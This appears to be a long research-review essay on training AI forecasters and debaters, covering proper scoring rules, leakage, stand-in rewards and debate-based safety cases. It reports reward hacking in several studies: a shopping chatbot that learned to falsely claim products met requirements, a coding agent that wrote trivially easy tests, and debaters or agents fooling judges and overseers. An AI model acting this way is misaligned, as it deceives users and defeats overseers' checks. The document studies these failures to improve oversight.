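*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general procedure with two separate roles. The predictor is the model being trained, in this case Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It is given a question and news articles published before a cutoff date. The resolver, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), uses articles published after the cutoff to decide whether the event happened. The resolver stays fixed during training and is never shown the predictor's forecasts, so the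 predictor can't persuade it to make a favourable decision, as a debater might persuade a judge. Any mistakes the resolver makes add noise to the rewards, but the predictor has no way to exploit them.

For each training question, the predictor reasons through the evidence four separate times and ends each attempt with a probability. The training program gives each probability a logarithmic score and subtracts the average of the four scores. It then makes reasoning that led to above-average scores more likely and reasoning that led to below-average scores less likely.

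Suppose the question is whether a past migration succeeded, the true chance was 0.5, and the four forecasts were 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the scores relative to the group's average are:

| Forecast | If the migration succeeded | If it failed | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.55 | +0.54 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| 0.6 | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
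| 0.8 | +0.43 | −0.72 | −0.14 |

After a success, the training favours 0.8 most, although it is the worst of the four forecasts, so the method needs thousands of questions.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and tested it on questions dated February 2025 or later. On 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, the Brier loss fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and the calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. They calculated the calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and measuring the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. On 500 machine-written questions, the Brier loss fell from 0.243 to 0.198.

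Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model helped much less, with a loss of 0.239 on the Metaculus questions. An untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters had a loss of 0.211.

These gains are large, but the untrained model was hardly better than a forecaster who always answers 0.5. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose software generates training questions of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released the training data and the model, so others can check it.

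### How the choice of score affects training

Every strictly proper score has the same best report, but scores differ in how strongly they push a model toward it when the model's forecasts are far off. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether this difference matters in practice. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with each of five scores as the reward, using the same 7,076 questions each time, and tested the resulting models on 965 others.

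All five trained versions had a lower Brier loss than the untrained model, which scored 0.186. The versions trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score differed negligibly, at 0.1648 and 0.1653. The highest loss among the five, 0.173, came from training on a rule that concentrates on errors near 0.5. Training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, compared with 0.110 for the untrained model.

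Training may teach a model only how often questions of this type end in "yes", which was 27 percent of the time in the training set and 28.5 percent in the test set. A forecaster who always answered 0.27 would have had a Brier loss of about 0.204 on the test questions. The models had lower losses, so they were clearly using more than this base rate. But the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, and part of the improvement came from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

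The study uses a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias, more information and less noise, meaning variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Training on the Brier score added the most information, and training on the logarithmic score left the least noise. A principal who acts on a single forecast has a reason to prefer low noise. Averaging many forecasts removes much of the noise, so a principal who does that may prefer the extra information.

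The comparison used one training run per score. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random seeds, the small differences in accuracy changed from seed to seed, though the contrast between information and noise remained. So there is little reason to expect a debater trained on one of these two scores to be more accurate than a debater trained on the other.

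The way the training algorithm scales scores can do more damage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for comparing a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score, as in the table above, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1 and the model's forecasts cluster around 0.1. Near that value, the Brier penalty for a "yes", (1 − r)², changes nine times as fast as the penalty for a "no", r². The group's scores are therefore nine times as spread out when the event happens, so after the division each "yes" counts for only a ninth of what it should. The true odds are 1 to 9, but the model learns as if they were 1 to 81, a probability of 0.012. The distortion gets worse as its forecasts fall towards that number.

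This happened in the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues. When they trained the model with the division, 39.3 percent of its forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model reasoned that Donald Trump was very unlikely to mention Ukraine at least twenty times at a press event, but then gave this a probability of zero. Without the division, 7.9 percent of the forecasts were in those ranges. However, some of that model's answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, so the team added penalties for both.

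*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the problem. For large groups and any strictly proper score, the division leaves the best report unchanged only if the scores are equally spread out under every possible outcome. In the paper's experiments, the division made the forecasts steadily worse by both the Brier and the logarithmic score. The answer the model rated most likely was still right about as often as before, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage.

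### Forecasting one event on several dates

A principal can ask the debaters for a new forecast every few days while the migrated system is running, and score all the forecasts when the month ends. AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues built, trains a model on repeated forecasts like these. On each date, the model searches for its own evidence in an archive limited to articles available by then, and reports probabilities. Once the outcome is known, it receives a Brier score for every date.

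The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. The test used 230 events from March to May 2026. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so the Brier loss adds up the squared errors over all the answers and can be as high as 2. Giving every answer equal probability produced a loss of 0.771. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.731 before training and 0.626 after it. Training on the same events with only one forecast date each reduced the loss only to 0.668. Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts, improving the loss by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

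Forecasting the same event on more dates does not produce more independent outcomes, since a single failure on the 20th resolves every earlier forecast of it. Repeated forecasts can still teach a model how much weight to give a piece of evidence three weeks ahead and how much to give it the day before.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model had become better at finding evidence or at turning evidence into probabilities. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained versions had found, then gave each set to several models that could not search. Every model's Brier loss was 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the trained version's articles. When both versions used the same articles, the trained version's Brier loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained version's, so most of the improvement came from better probabilities.

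A notebook that carried the model's beliefs from one date to the next did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards each date separately, so the model gets no reward for writing a note that improves a later forecast.

### Leakage of later information

All of these results depend on the model not knowing the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between later information that leaks in through the material the model receives and information the model may have absorbed from its original training data.

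Suppose the company gives a model the entries in the server's maintenance log dated 14 March or earlier. If an engineer went back on 20 March and added "caused the outage" to one of them, the entry still has its earlier date, and the model can read the answer. News archives have the same problem when a publisher updates an article without changing its date. *Future-as-Label* excludes articles with missing or ambiguous dates and uses only training events settled after Qwen3-32B's training data ended.

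The selection of questions can also leak information. If a researcher collects settled questions in June, a question like "Will this happen by December?" can be included only if the event has already happened. A model could then learn to answer "yes" whenever the deadline is distant, whatever the event. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also made sure that every test forecast came after the last training question had been settled, and they used another AI model to flag news items with information that nobody should have had on the forecast date.

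A model that remembers leaked outcomes should do much better on events from before the end of its training data than on events just after it. It may also be nearly certain about events that looked open at the time, give reasons that mention later facts, or forecast as accurately a month ahead as a day ahead. None of these signs is conclusive. Xu and colleagues note, for example, that accuracy often declines as events get further from a model's training period, which can also happen because the world has changed. A sudden drop at the end of the training data suggests leakage more strongly than a gradual decline.

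Questions that nobody can answer yet are the safest test, since no model can have memorised their outcomes. But each question works only once, and the researcher has to wait for the result. Models that search the live web may also find fabricated pages. Searching a frozen archive instead avoids this, but researchers do not yet know how well results from archives predict performance on live questions.

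### AI forecasters and skilled people

Groups of people still forecast better in most of these comparisons, but the models involved are older or smaller than the strongest ones of October 2026. In the 2025 experiment, Polymarket's prices had a Brier loss of 0.151 on the same questions and dates, well below the trained model's 0.190, where lower is better. Ye and colleagues compared several models with the crowd's forecast on the questions from March to May 2026, and all the models had a worse average logarithmic score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, scoring 0.36 worse than the crowd, while AlphaBet scored 0.40 worse and its untrained version 0.73 worse.

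A market price combines the judgement of many people, so it is harder to beat than one skilled forecaster. Xu and colleagues report that experts beat the models tested on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions that are still open when the models answer. They also report that one system matched superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. That system splits up the search for evidence, then reconciles and recalibrates several forecasts. In September 2026 the Hindustan Times reported the first win by an AI in one of Metaculus's seasonal cups, though a single tournament win can be largely due to luck.

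The best AI systems can therefore probably compete with skilled individuals at forecasting public events, but these results do not show that they can beat a good market. Nobody runs a market on whether one company's database will fail within the month, so a principal judging a debate on that question would have neither a crowd forecast nor the crowd's track record to compare the debaters with.

### Whether discussion improves forecasts

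In several experiments, AI forecasters read each other's reasons before settling on a probability. They cooperate and get no reward for defeating one another.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model first made its own forecast, then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them and revised its own. The median of the revised forecasts was the group's forecast. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others consisted of three copies of one model. Group members had either the same background information or different parts of it. Forecasts were scored by log loss, the negative of the logarithmic score, so lower is better.

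| Group | Information | Before discussion | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion lowered the log loss of mixed groups by 0.020, or about 4 percent, but did not help groups of copies. This improvement is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability on the true outcome from about 0.61 to 0.62. Only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a standard correction for four comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

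The experiment also could not show whether forecasters benefit from pooling what they know. The background information didn't significantly improve the forecasts even before any discussion, so there may have been nothing useful to pool.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, designed an experiment on pooling evidence. They collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 Polymarket questions and used three copies of GPT-5.4 mini. All three copies received the half of the documents most relevant to the question, and the researchers divided the rest so that each copy had some that the others lacked. The copies forecast, read each other's reasons, and forecast again.

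Dividing the evidence is meant to make the copies' mistakes less alike. If three forecasters make errors of the same average size and each pair's errors have correlation c, averaging the forecasts leaves a fraction (1 + 2c)/3 of the error variance. Averaging therefore removes none of the variance when c = 1, as for perfect copies with identical evidence, and a third of it when c = 0.5. Li and colleagues get a correlation of 0.5 from a simple model in which half of each forecaster's error comes from shared documents and half from private ones. The model assumes that errors from different documents are independent, which they acknowledge is only approximately true when all the documents concern the same question.

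The full method had a Brier loss of 0.178. A single copy with all the documents scored 0.201, and a method the paper calls "standard debate", in which agents with identical evidence revise their answers after reading each other's, scored 0.202. When the copies divided the evidence but exchanged only their numerical forecasts, the loss was 0.211, so sharing reasons seems to help. Adding a third round of discussion raised the full method's loss to 0.196.

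It is less certain that dividing the evidence helps. When all three copies received every document and nothing else changed, the loss was 0.193, which is 0.015 worse than the best result. But in a separate test, apparently of the same model, the full method's loss averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between runs, so most of the advantage could be luck. There is better evidence that discussion helps, because it lowered the three-run average loss for all three models tested, by between 0.005 and 0.021.

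The documents come from before each market was settled. This is a weaker safeguard than a fixed forecast date well before the event, because an article from the last day may all but reveal the answer. Such articles would make all the methods look better than they are, though the comparison between them may still be fair.

### From cooperation to opposed debaters

In the experiment with divided evidence, Li and colleagues gave extreme forecasts more weight in the final average because these tended to come from agents with stronger private evidence. Under their formula, a forecast of 0.95 counts about seven times as much as one of 0.6. This works as long as agents aren't rewarded for swaying the final forecast, as opposed debaters would be. If Alice earned more whenever the final forecast favoured migrating tonight, she would report 0.99. She would also withhold any private document that helped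 Bob, which a cooperative agent has no reason to do.

*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) is an older proposal with elements of both approaches. Human or artificial agents argue about whether a proposed probability is too high or too low. In the paper's example, the group puts the chance that the organisers postpone or cancel the Tokyo Olympics at 15 percent. One agent proposes 75 percent because a poll shows that most Japanese people want the Games cancelled. Others argue that the organisers will ignore the public, or that opposition parties will use the poll to apply pressure. The agents vote for or against each argument, with no judge to declare a winner, and give their own forecasts. The system blocks any forecast it classes as irrational given the agent's own arguments and votes, then combines the rest.

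Recent training experiments in which a judge picks a winner have used questions whose answers are already available. Siegel, Jaques and Shah (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to answer and another to criticise before a weaker AI judge. When they trained a single model on the judge's approval alone, it quickly learned to win approval without being right. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round of debate made up for this. They warn that without limits on the two models, the critic may learn to fool the judge instead.

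In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a debate critic improved the judge's decisions on programming and logic tasks only if the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals made no difference. They do not claim that the result carries over to subjects where answers are harder to check.

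If a similar condition holds for forecasts, Bob can help the judge only if his probabilities are better than those the judge would reach alone. A principal can check this in advance by asking both about settled questions and comparing their Brier losses. If the judge does better, more argument from Bob is unlikely to help. Training on past outcomes might then improve Bob's forecasts before he debates.

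Neither of these two papers takes the further step of rewarding Bob for the outcome while he argues against Alice. A brief search of preprints since June 2025 for experiments that train opposed debaters on later outcomes found no other papers. The closest result is from Siegel and colleagues, who used known correct answers to train a critic to convince the judge. The critic learned, but slowly. It would probably learn even more slowly from outcomes, because they are noisier than correct answers.

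### Events that the model cannot change

In the forecasting experiments, the model's forecasts could not affect the events they predicted. For example, an election in November 2024 was over before anyone trained a model on it in 2025. Proper scores therefore reward honesty in these experiments, and the model gains nothing in training by making an event happen.

For the same reason, the experiments cannot show what a trained forecaster will do once its forecasts have consequences. *Future-as-Label* leaves feedback between forecasts and events for later work. Xu and colleagues describe FutureWorld, which trains a forecaster on questions that are still open when it makes its forecasts and rewards it once they are settled. If people read and acted on those forecasts, the events would no longer be independent of the forecasts. Hudson has tested competing forecasters whose predictions guide decisions,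 but only in a toy setting, which a later section describes.

In the database case, Alice's forecast affects whether the agent migrates tonight. If the agent runs on the same model as Bob, it may be able to cause the outage that Bob has forecast. The principal could learn from a low Brier loss on thousands of past news events that Alice and Bob can estimate probabilities well, but not whether either would try to make a forecast come true.

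## What to reward while the outcome is still unknown

The principal can score debates about past events immediately, but tonight's migration will have no outcome until the end of the month. To reward the debaters sooner, the principal needs a stand-in, meaning anything it rewards in place of the outcome.

Under the Brier score, a debater does best by reporting m, the average value it expects the stand-in x to take. The expected loss from reporting r is the variance of x plus (r − m)², which is smallest when r = m. So an honest debater forecasts the stand-in, and the principal has to work out what to conclude about the migration from that forecast.

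### An early indicator

Suppose the new server runs a set of automatic checks 48 hours after a migration. In the company's records, the server passed in 80 percent of the migrations that eventually succeeded and in 30 percent of those that eventually failed. Tonight's migration has a 0.5 chance of success, so the chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If the principal pays Alice for predicting the checks, her honest report is 0.55. For the weekend the honest report is 0.425, although the chance of success is only 0.25. The principal can recover the chance of success with

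(report − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3)

The conversion doubles every error, so a report that is off by 0.05 gives a chance of success that is off by 0.1. By the earlier formula, detecting an error of 0.1 in the chance of success takes about 400 outcomes or about 1,600 indicator results. Indicator results arrive in two days, so they suit a principal with many migrations and little time.

The formula also assumes that the pass rates of 80 and 30 percent stay the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent can rent extra computing capacity for the first two days. This doesn't prevent later outages, but the server now passes the checks in 70 percent of the migrations that eventually fail, instead of 30. If the agent waits for the weekend and rents the capacity, the chance of success is still 0.25. An honest debater reports a 0.725 chance of passing the checks, which the principal's formula converts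 to a 0.85 chance of success. The worse action therefore looks much better than migrating tonight, even though both debaters are honest.

The principal could ask for two more forecasts, the chance of success if the server passes the checks and the chance if it does not. For the weekend with rented capacity these are about 0.28 and 0.18, and combining them with the 0.725 chance of passing gives the correct 0.25 chance of success. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Tereick proposes that domain experts suggest the indicators and skilled forecasters supply the probabilities. But the two extra forecasts are also about the distant outcome, so the principal still can't score them.

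For those, Tereick sketches a method adapted from work by Radanovic and Faltings. Each forecaster predicts both the indicator and the outcome given the indicator. To score a forecaster, the organiser draws two others at random and finds the one whose indicator forecast is closer to that forecaster's. If the same person's forecast of the outcome given the indicator is not also the closer one, the organiser penalises the forecaster being scored. The idea is that people who have learned the same facts should agree on both questions. The method needs at least three forecasters, so Alice and Bob can't use it on their own.

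Using several indicators makes it harder to improve the indicators without improving the outcome. Rented capacity would help the server pass a speed test but not a test for missing records. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend a cluster of indicators, each strongly related to the outcome and only weakly related to the others. To choose which questions to use as indicators, they ask forecasters how likely the distant event is if the answer to a question is yes and if it is no. They then divide the gap between the two average forecasts by the spread of opinion within each case. By this measure, a question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series scores close to zero as an indicator of AI risk.

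### A later forecast by someone better informed

On the 10th of the month, a reviewer who has read ten days of logs will know much more than the debaters do tonight. Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to forecast 0.8 or 0.2, and either forecast will be accurate. If the principal scores Alice against that forecast and she reports r, her expected loss is 0.09 + (0.5 − r)², so she should report 0.5. The reviewer's forecast varies less than the outcome, which makes the scores less noisy, so detecting an error of 0.1 takes 144 questions instead of 400.

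This works if the reviewer's forecasts are accurate on average and the reviewer knows everything Alice knows. If Alice has found a hardware fault that lowers the chance to 0.3, but she expects the reviewer to miss it and forecast 0.5 on average, she scores best by reporting 0.5. Telling the reviewer about the fault would solve that problem, but a reviewer who listens to Alice can also be misled by her, and she would then score well for matching the reviewer's mistake.

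*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market meant to avoid both problems by giving the later forecaster a lot of independent information. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier reports, has some private evidence and states a probability once. After every report the market closes with a fixed probability, say one in ten, and the last report serves as the answer. The last few participants get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for how much closer they moved the probability to the final report, measured by the expected logarithmic score when the final report is treated as the true probability.

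For example, if the probability was 0.4 and the market finally closes at 0.5, a participant who moved it to 0.5 scores about 0.03 bits. A participant who moved it to 0.6 scores zero, and one who moved it above 0.6 gets a negative score. If everybody repeats the same number regardless of the evidence, everybody scores zero, which removes a common way of gaming such schemes.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market, meaning that a participant who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. The proof assumes that participants are rational, care only about their average payment and start from the same beliefs about how evidence relates to the answer. It also assumes that different evidence leads to different probabilities, so a participant can work out from a report what the reporter must have seen, and that each participant's evidence is independent of everyone else's,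 conditional on the answer. Finally, the pool of informed participants must be large enough that the final report contains much more information than any one participant had.

Srinivasan and colleagues note that standard prediction markets rely on nearly the same assumptions. A debate violates several of them, because Alice and Bob are the only participants, speak repeatedly, and read the same logs. If they are copies of one model, they will also tend to misread the logs in the same way. Bob's later report would then repeat Alice's mistake, and Alice would earn a reward for it.

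### Other forecasters' judgments

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which removes the need for a better-informed person. The organiser randomly assigns accurate forecasters to two separate teams and pays each team for predicting the other's median forecast. Forecasts about 2050 can then be scored within days. The method is useful only if the forecasters being predicted are themselves trying to find the truth.

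Simpler versions of this idea discourage people from using what they know. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) describes two players who earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognise the species. The median of a whole team's answers is a better target, since private knowledge is more likely to influence it.

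Teams can also agree on a bad answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They can all answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, since anyone who departs from it while the others keep to it loses the prize. To make the careful answer the only equilibrium, the organiser must convince everyone that at least one forecaster will do the work regardless, and that people who do the work will reach the same answer. Karger and colleagues therefore want to use superforecasters, who have reputations to protect.

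Scoring AI debaters on how well they predict each other's forecasts has a serious weakness. Two copies of a model with the same information can predict each other almost perfectly by reporting their first guess, so they would score very well even if the guess was bad. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between human teams may also reflect a shared misconception.

The experimental support comes mostly from an earlier study by Karger and others, which Lehmann reviews. The study randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups for ten forecasting tasks. One group was not paid for accuracy, another was paid according to a proper score, and the third was told it would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the unpaid group. But because it was predicting superforecasters, the experiment did not test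 ordinary teams that score each other.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that nobody should rely on them in practice yet, because the evidence is sparse and weak. Participants often do not understand how their answers affect their pay. A model does not need to understand how its reward is calculated, because training adjusts it toward whatever answers get more reward. The incentives may therefore work better on models than on people, but the model would also be more likely to find a lazy equilibrium.

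Karger and colleagues suggest asking a reciprocal question alongside every ordinary one, so an organiser can see how well the two agree as outcomes arrive. They expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens. Their graphs are projections, and they say nobody yet knows how fast the agreement will fade.

### Grading the reasoning

A principal can also ignore the final probability and reward how the debater arrived at it. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model this way in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. They divided each run into segments, and after each segment the model summarised its evidence and current probabilities. Another AI model, which did not know the outcome, then graded the segment with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria.

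The rubric covers five subjects: the search for information, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the basis for the probabilities, and the accuracy of the summary. Each subject has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the share of available points that the segment earned. If the model invented a fact, used leaked information about the outcome or committed another serious violation, the reward is −1 regardless of the points earned.

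The researchers started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained it to imitate example runs with the summaries, and then applied the rubric rewards using either GRPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They tested the model on 229 settled questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket. The table gives the Brier losses.

| Model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.198 | 0.221 |
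| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric rewards, with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After rubric rewards, with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

Rewarding good reasoning can improve forecasts even when the reward doesn't depend on outcomes, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. On Polymarket, most of the improvement came from the earlier steps, and the gain from GRPO was only 0.002. The Polymarket questions all came from a single week, and the human forecasts used for comparison still did better, at 0.134.

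Chai and colleagues justify the rubric with an analysis of 150 runs on 30 questions. Runs with errors in their reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without errors. They take this as evidence that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning, but it could also mean that the errors on their list make little difference to accuracy.

If a principal rewarded Alice and Bob by rubric, they would predict what the grader approves of. Alice could search thoroughly, cite reliable sources, separate facts from assumptions and still be wrong by 0.3 without losing any reward. The principal can check a rubric on short-term questions, as this experiment did, but cannot check whether the same habits lead to good forecasts thirty years ahead.

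### A judge trained on resolved questions

A principal that already has many forecasts with known outcomes can use them to train the judge. The company would hold debates about its past migrations, score the judge's final probability against what happened, and adjust the judge until its probabilities were accurate. It would then stop training the judge and use it in debates whose outcomes are still far off, rewarding the debaters for predicting, or moving, the judge's final probability.

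A judge trained on outcomes has learned which arguments tend to accompany success, whereas the designers of a rubric have to guess. Karger and colleagues propose a measure that could help train such a judge. They rate an explanation by how much it reduces its readers' average Brier loss, so an explanation that persuades people of something false gets a negative rating.

The judge may become less accurate as debaters train against it. Suppose it gave a probability of 0.8 in 100 of the past debates, and 80 of those migrations succeeded. Alice then learns in training that a long list of passed tests moves the judge to 0.8 even when the true chance is 0.5. Only about half of the migrations that get a 0.8 this way will succeed, and the principal won't notice until enough of the outcomes are known. The principal can limit the damage by continuing to score the judge on questions that resolve quickly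 and retraining it when its accuracy drops.

There is less protection against a difference in subject between the training questions and the long-term ones. The training set contains only questions that resolved in time for training, so a judge trained on month-long migrations may have learned nothing about the slow problems that determine whether a system is still running in ten years, such as a supplier going out of business.

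### Advice judged after simulated consequences

In an ordinary debate, the judge decides before the consequences are known, and the debaters can influence what the judge expects them to be. Companies have the same problem when they train chatbots on users' ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared RLHF with a method in which the evaluator sees a simulation of the advice's consequences before rating it.

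The main setting was an online shop. A user wants, for instance, a television with 8K resolution and considers three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The user asks questions, then buys one product or none. In the ordinary version, the evaluator rates the chatbot at this point. In the hindsight version, a language model simulates the result of the purchase before the evaluator gives a rating, so the user might first discover that the television lacks 8K. Throughout training, the evaluator was a large language model rather than a person.

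The researchers scored how well the purchase served the user. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid. As they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while this score fell below zero, because it had learned to falsely claim that products met the requirement. When they trained on hindsight ratings, both the ratings and the score rose.

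Two hundred people used the two trained chatbots. After deciding whether to buy, each person rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
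| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally when they received the advice, although one left its users worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. A judge who rules at the end of a debate must also decide before the outcome is known, but can hear an opponent's objections first.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words do not affect the simulation and the chatbot therefore gains nothing by trying to distort it. That removes a reason to deceive, but an inaccurate simulation still rewards bad advice. In the shop example, the television already has or lacks 8K when the user asks, but nobody knows tonight whether the migration will succeed, so a simulator would have to forecast it. If the simulated system stays up 70 percent of the time, honest debaters will learn to report 0.7,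 whatever the true chance is.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends the opposite for agents that take several steps. An ordinary agent learns to choose each step to increase all later rewards, so it may learn to use an early step to make a later reward easier to get, and people may not notice. The paper's method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, so what actually happens later never affects that reward.

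In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, then wrote poor code that passed. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version used the same rewards, but the reward for passing the tests did not influence how the model learned to write them. It earned less measured reward but did better on the good tests.

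The researchers also tried to automate the overseer by having a frozen model finish the task after the agent's first step and using the result as the approval for that step. The exploitation came back in a task where the agent was not supposed to use certain information. The agent learned to shape its first step so that the frozen model would use the information anyway. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results.

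Farquhar and colleagues discuss *RLHS* as a proposal to address sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Sycophancy needs only one step, and they prefer to handle single-step problems with other methods such as scalable oversight, the family of techniques that includes debate. MONA can't stop an agent from exploiting its reward in a single step. In the coding experiment, for example, an agent could still write a program that lists the expected answers. An agent trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. They consider MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones.

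The experimental results are compatible. In the shop, the utility measured what the user wanted and the chatbot could not change the televisions, so showing the evaluator the result removed an opportunity to deceive. In the coding task, the agent wrote the tests that later measured its success, so rewarding results gave it a reason to write bad tests. The disagreement is over which matters more for future systems, the danger of rewarding results when the system can influence how they are measured or the danger of rewarding foresight when the overseer's expectations are easy to manipulate.

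For the migration, this suggests rewarding the debaters and the agent differently. The principal can reward Alice and Bob based on the outcome, provided they only forecast it (forecasters who can influence the outcome need separate treatment). The principal should reward the agent that carries out the forty commands for each command before the results are in, and could base that reward on a debate about the command. If the same model is both debater and agent, training it as a debater also teaches it that a good result at the end of the month is rewarded, which weakens the separation.

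### What no later payment can do

In theory, even a small chance of being scored is enough to encourage honest forecasts. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper when the principal multiplies it by a constant, including the probability that anyone checks. The principal could collect forecasts for a thousand migrations, check ten at random and multiply the rewards for those ten by a hundred. Honest forecasts would still earn the highest expected reward, although the rewards would be much noisier.

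As with the rule for voiding forecasts, the chance of receiving the reward must not depend on what happens. Lehmann describes an adviser who estimates the risk that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter and is paid by the firm at the end of that quarter. The firm won't pay if it goes bankrupt, so the adviser does best by reporting zero risk. Similarly, if Alice expects the company to shut her down after a disastrous migration, her score for predicting a disaster doesn't affect what she reports. Giving part of the reward in advance doesn't help unless the principal can take it back.

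A debater may also recognise when a question will be scored too late to affect it. If the principal trains Alice on month-long forecasts and then asks about 2060, she can tell this from the date alone. She may stay honest because training made honesty a habit, but the scoring rule doesn't guarantee that she will.

A debater that expects to be scored on the outcome can still be wrong. If the agent deletes the old database and the new one fails, the outcome shows that Alice was overconfident and helps to train her for the next migration, but scoring her does not restore the company's lost records.

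*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this limit an explicit condition. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and this one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It rests on four claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, good play means it is mostly honest, its error rate stays low during use because training continues, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

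The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, where the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a failed migration costs at most $1,000 and the company retrains its agent after every 30 migrations, it risks losing at most $30,000 between retrainings. Waiting for month-end outcomes increases the number of decisions between retrainings, which is a good reason to use a stand-in that arrives sooner. Retraining more often does not help if one migration can destroy the company.

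The risk also depends on how many errors a disaster requires. Suppose a migration takes 40 commands, the agent gets 2 percent of its commands wrong, and errors are independent. The probability of a disaster is 55 percent if one bad command is enough, but about 0.1 percent if it takes five. Buhl and colleagues do not assume independence, because a hostile system might coordinate its errors. They propose running the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection, for about twelve hours at a time, and resetting it after each run. A paper would leave the datacentre only if it passed every debate in a series about its accuracy.

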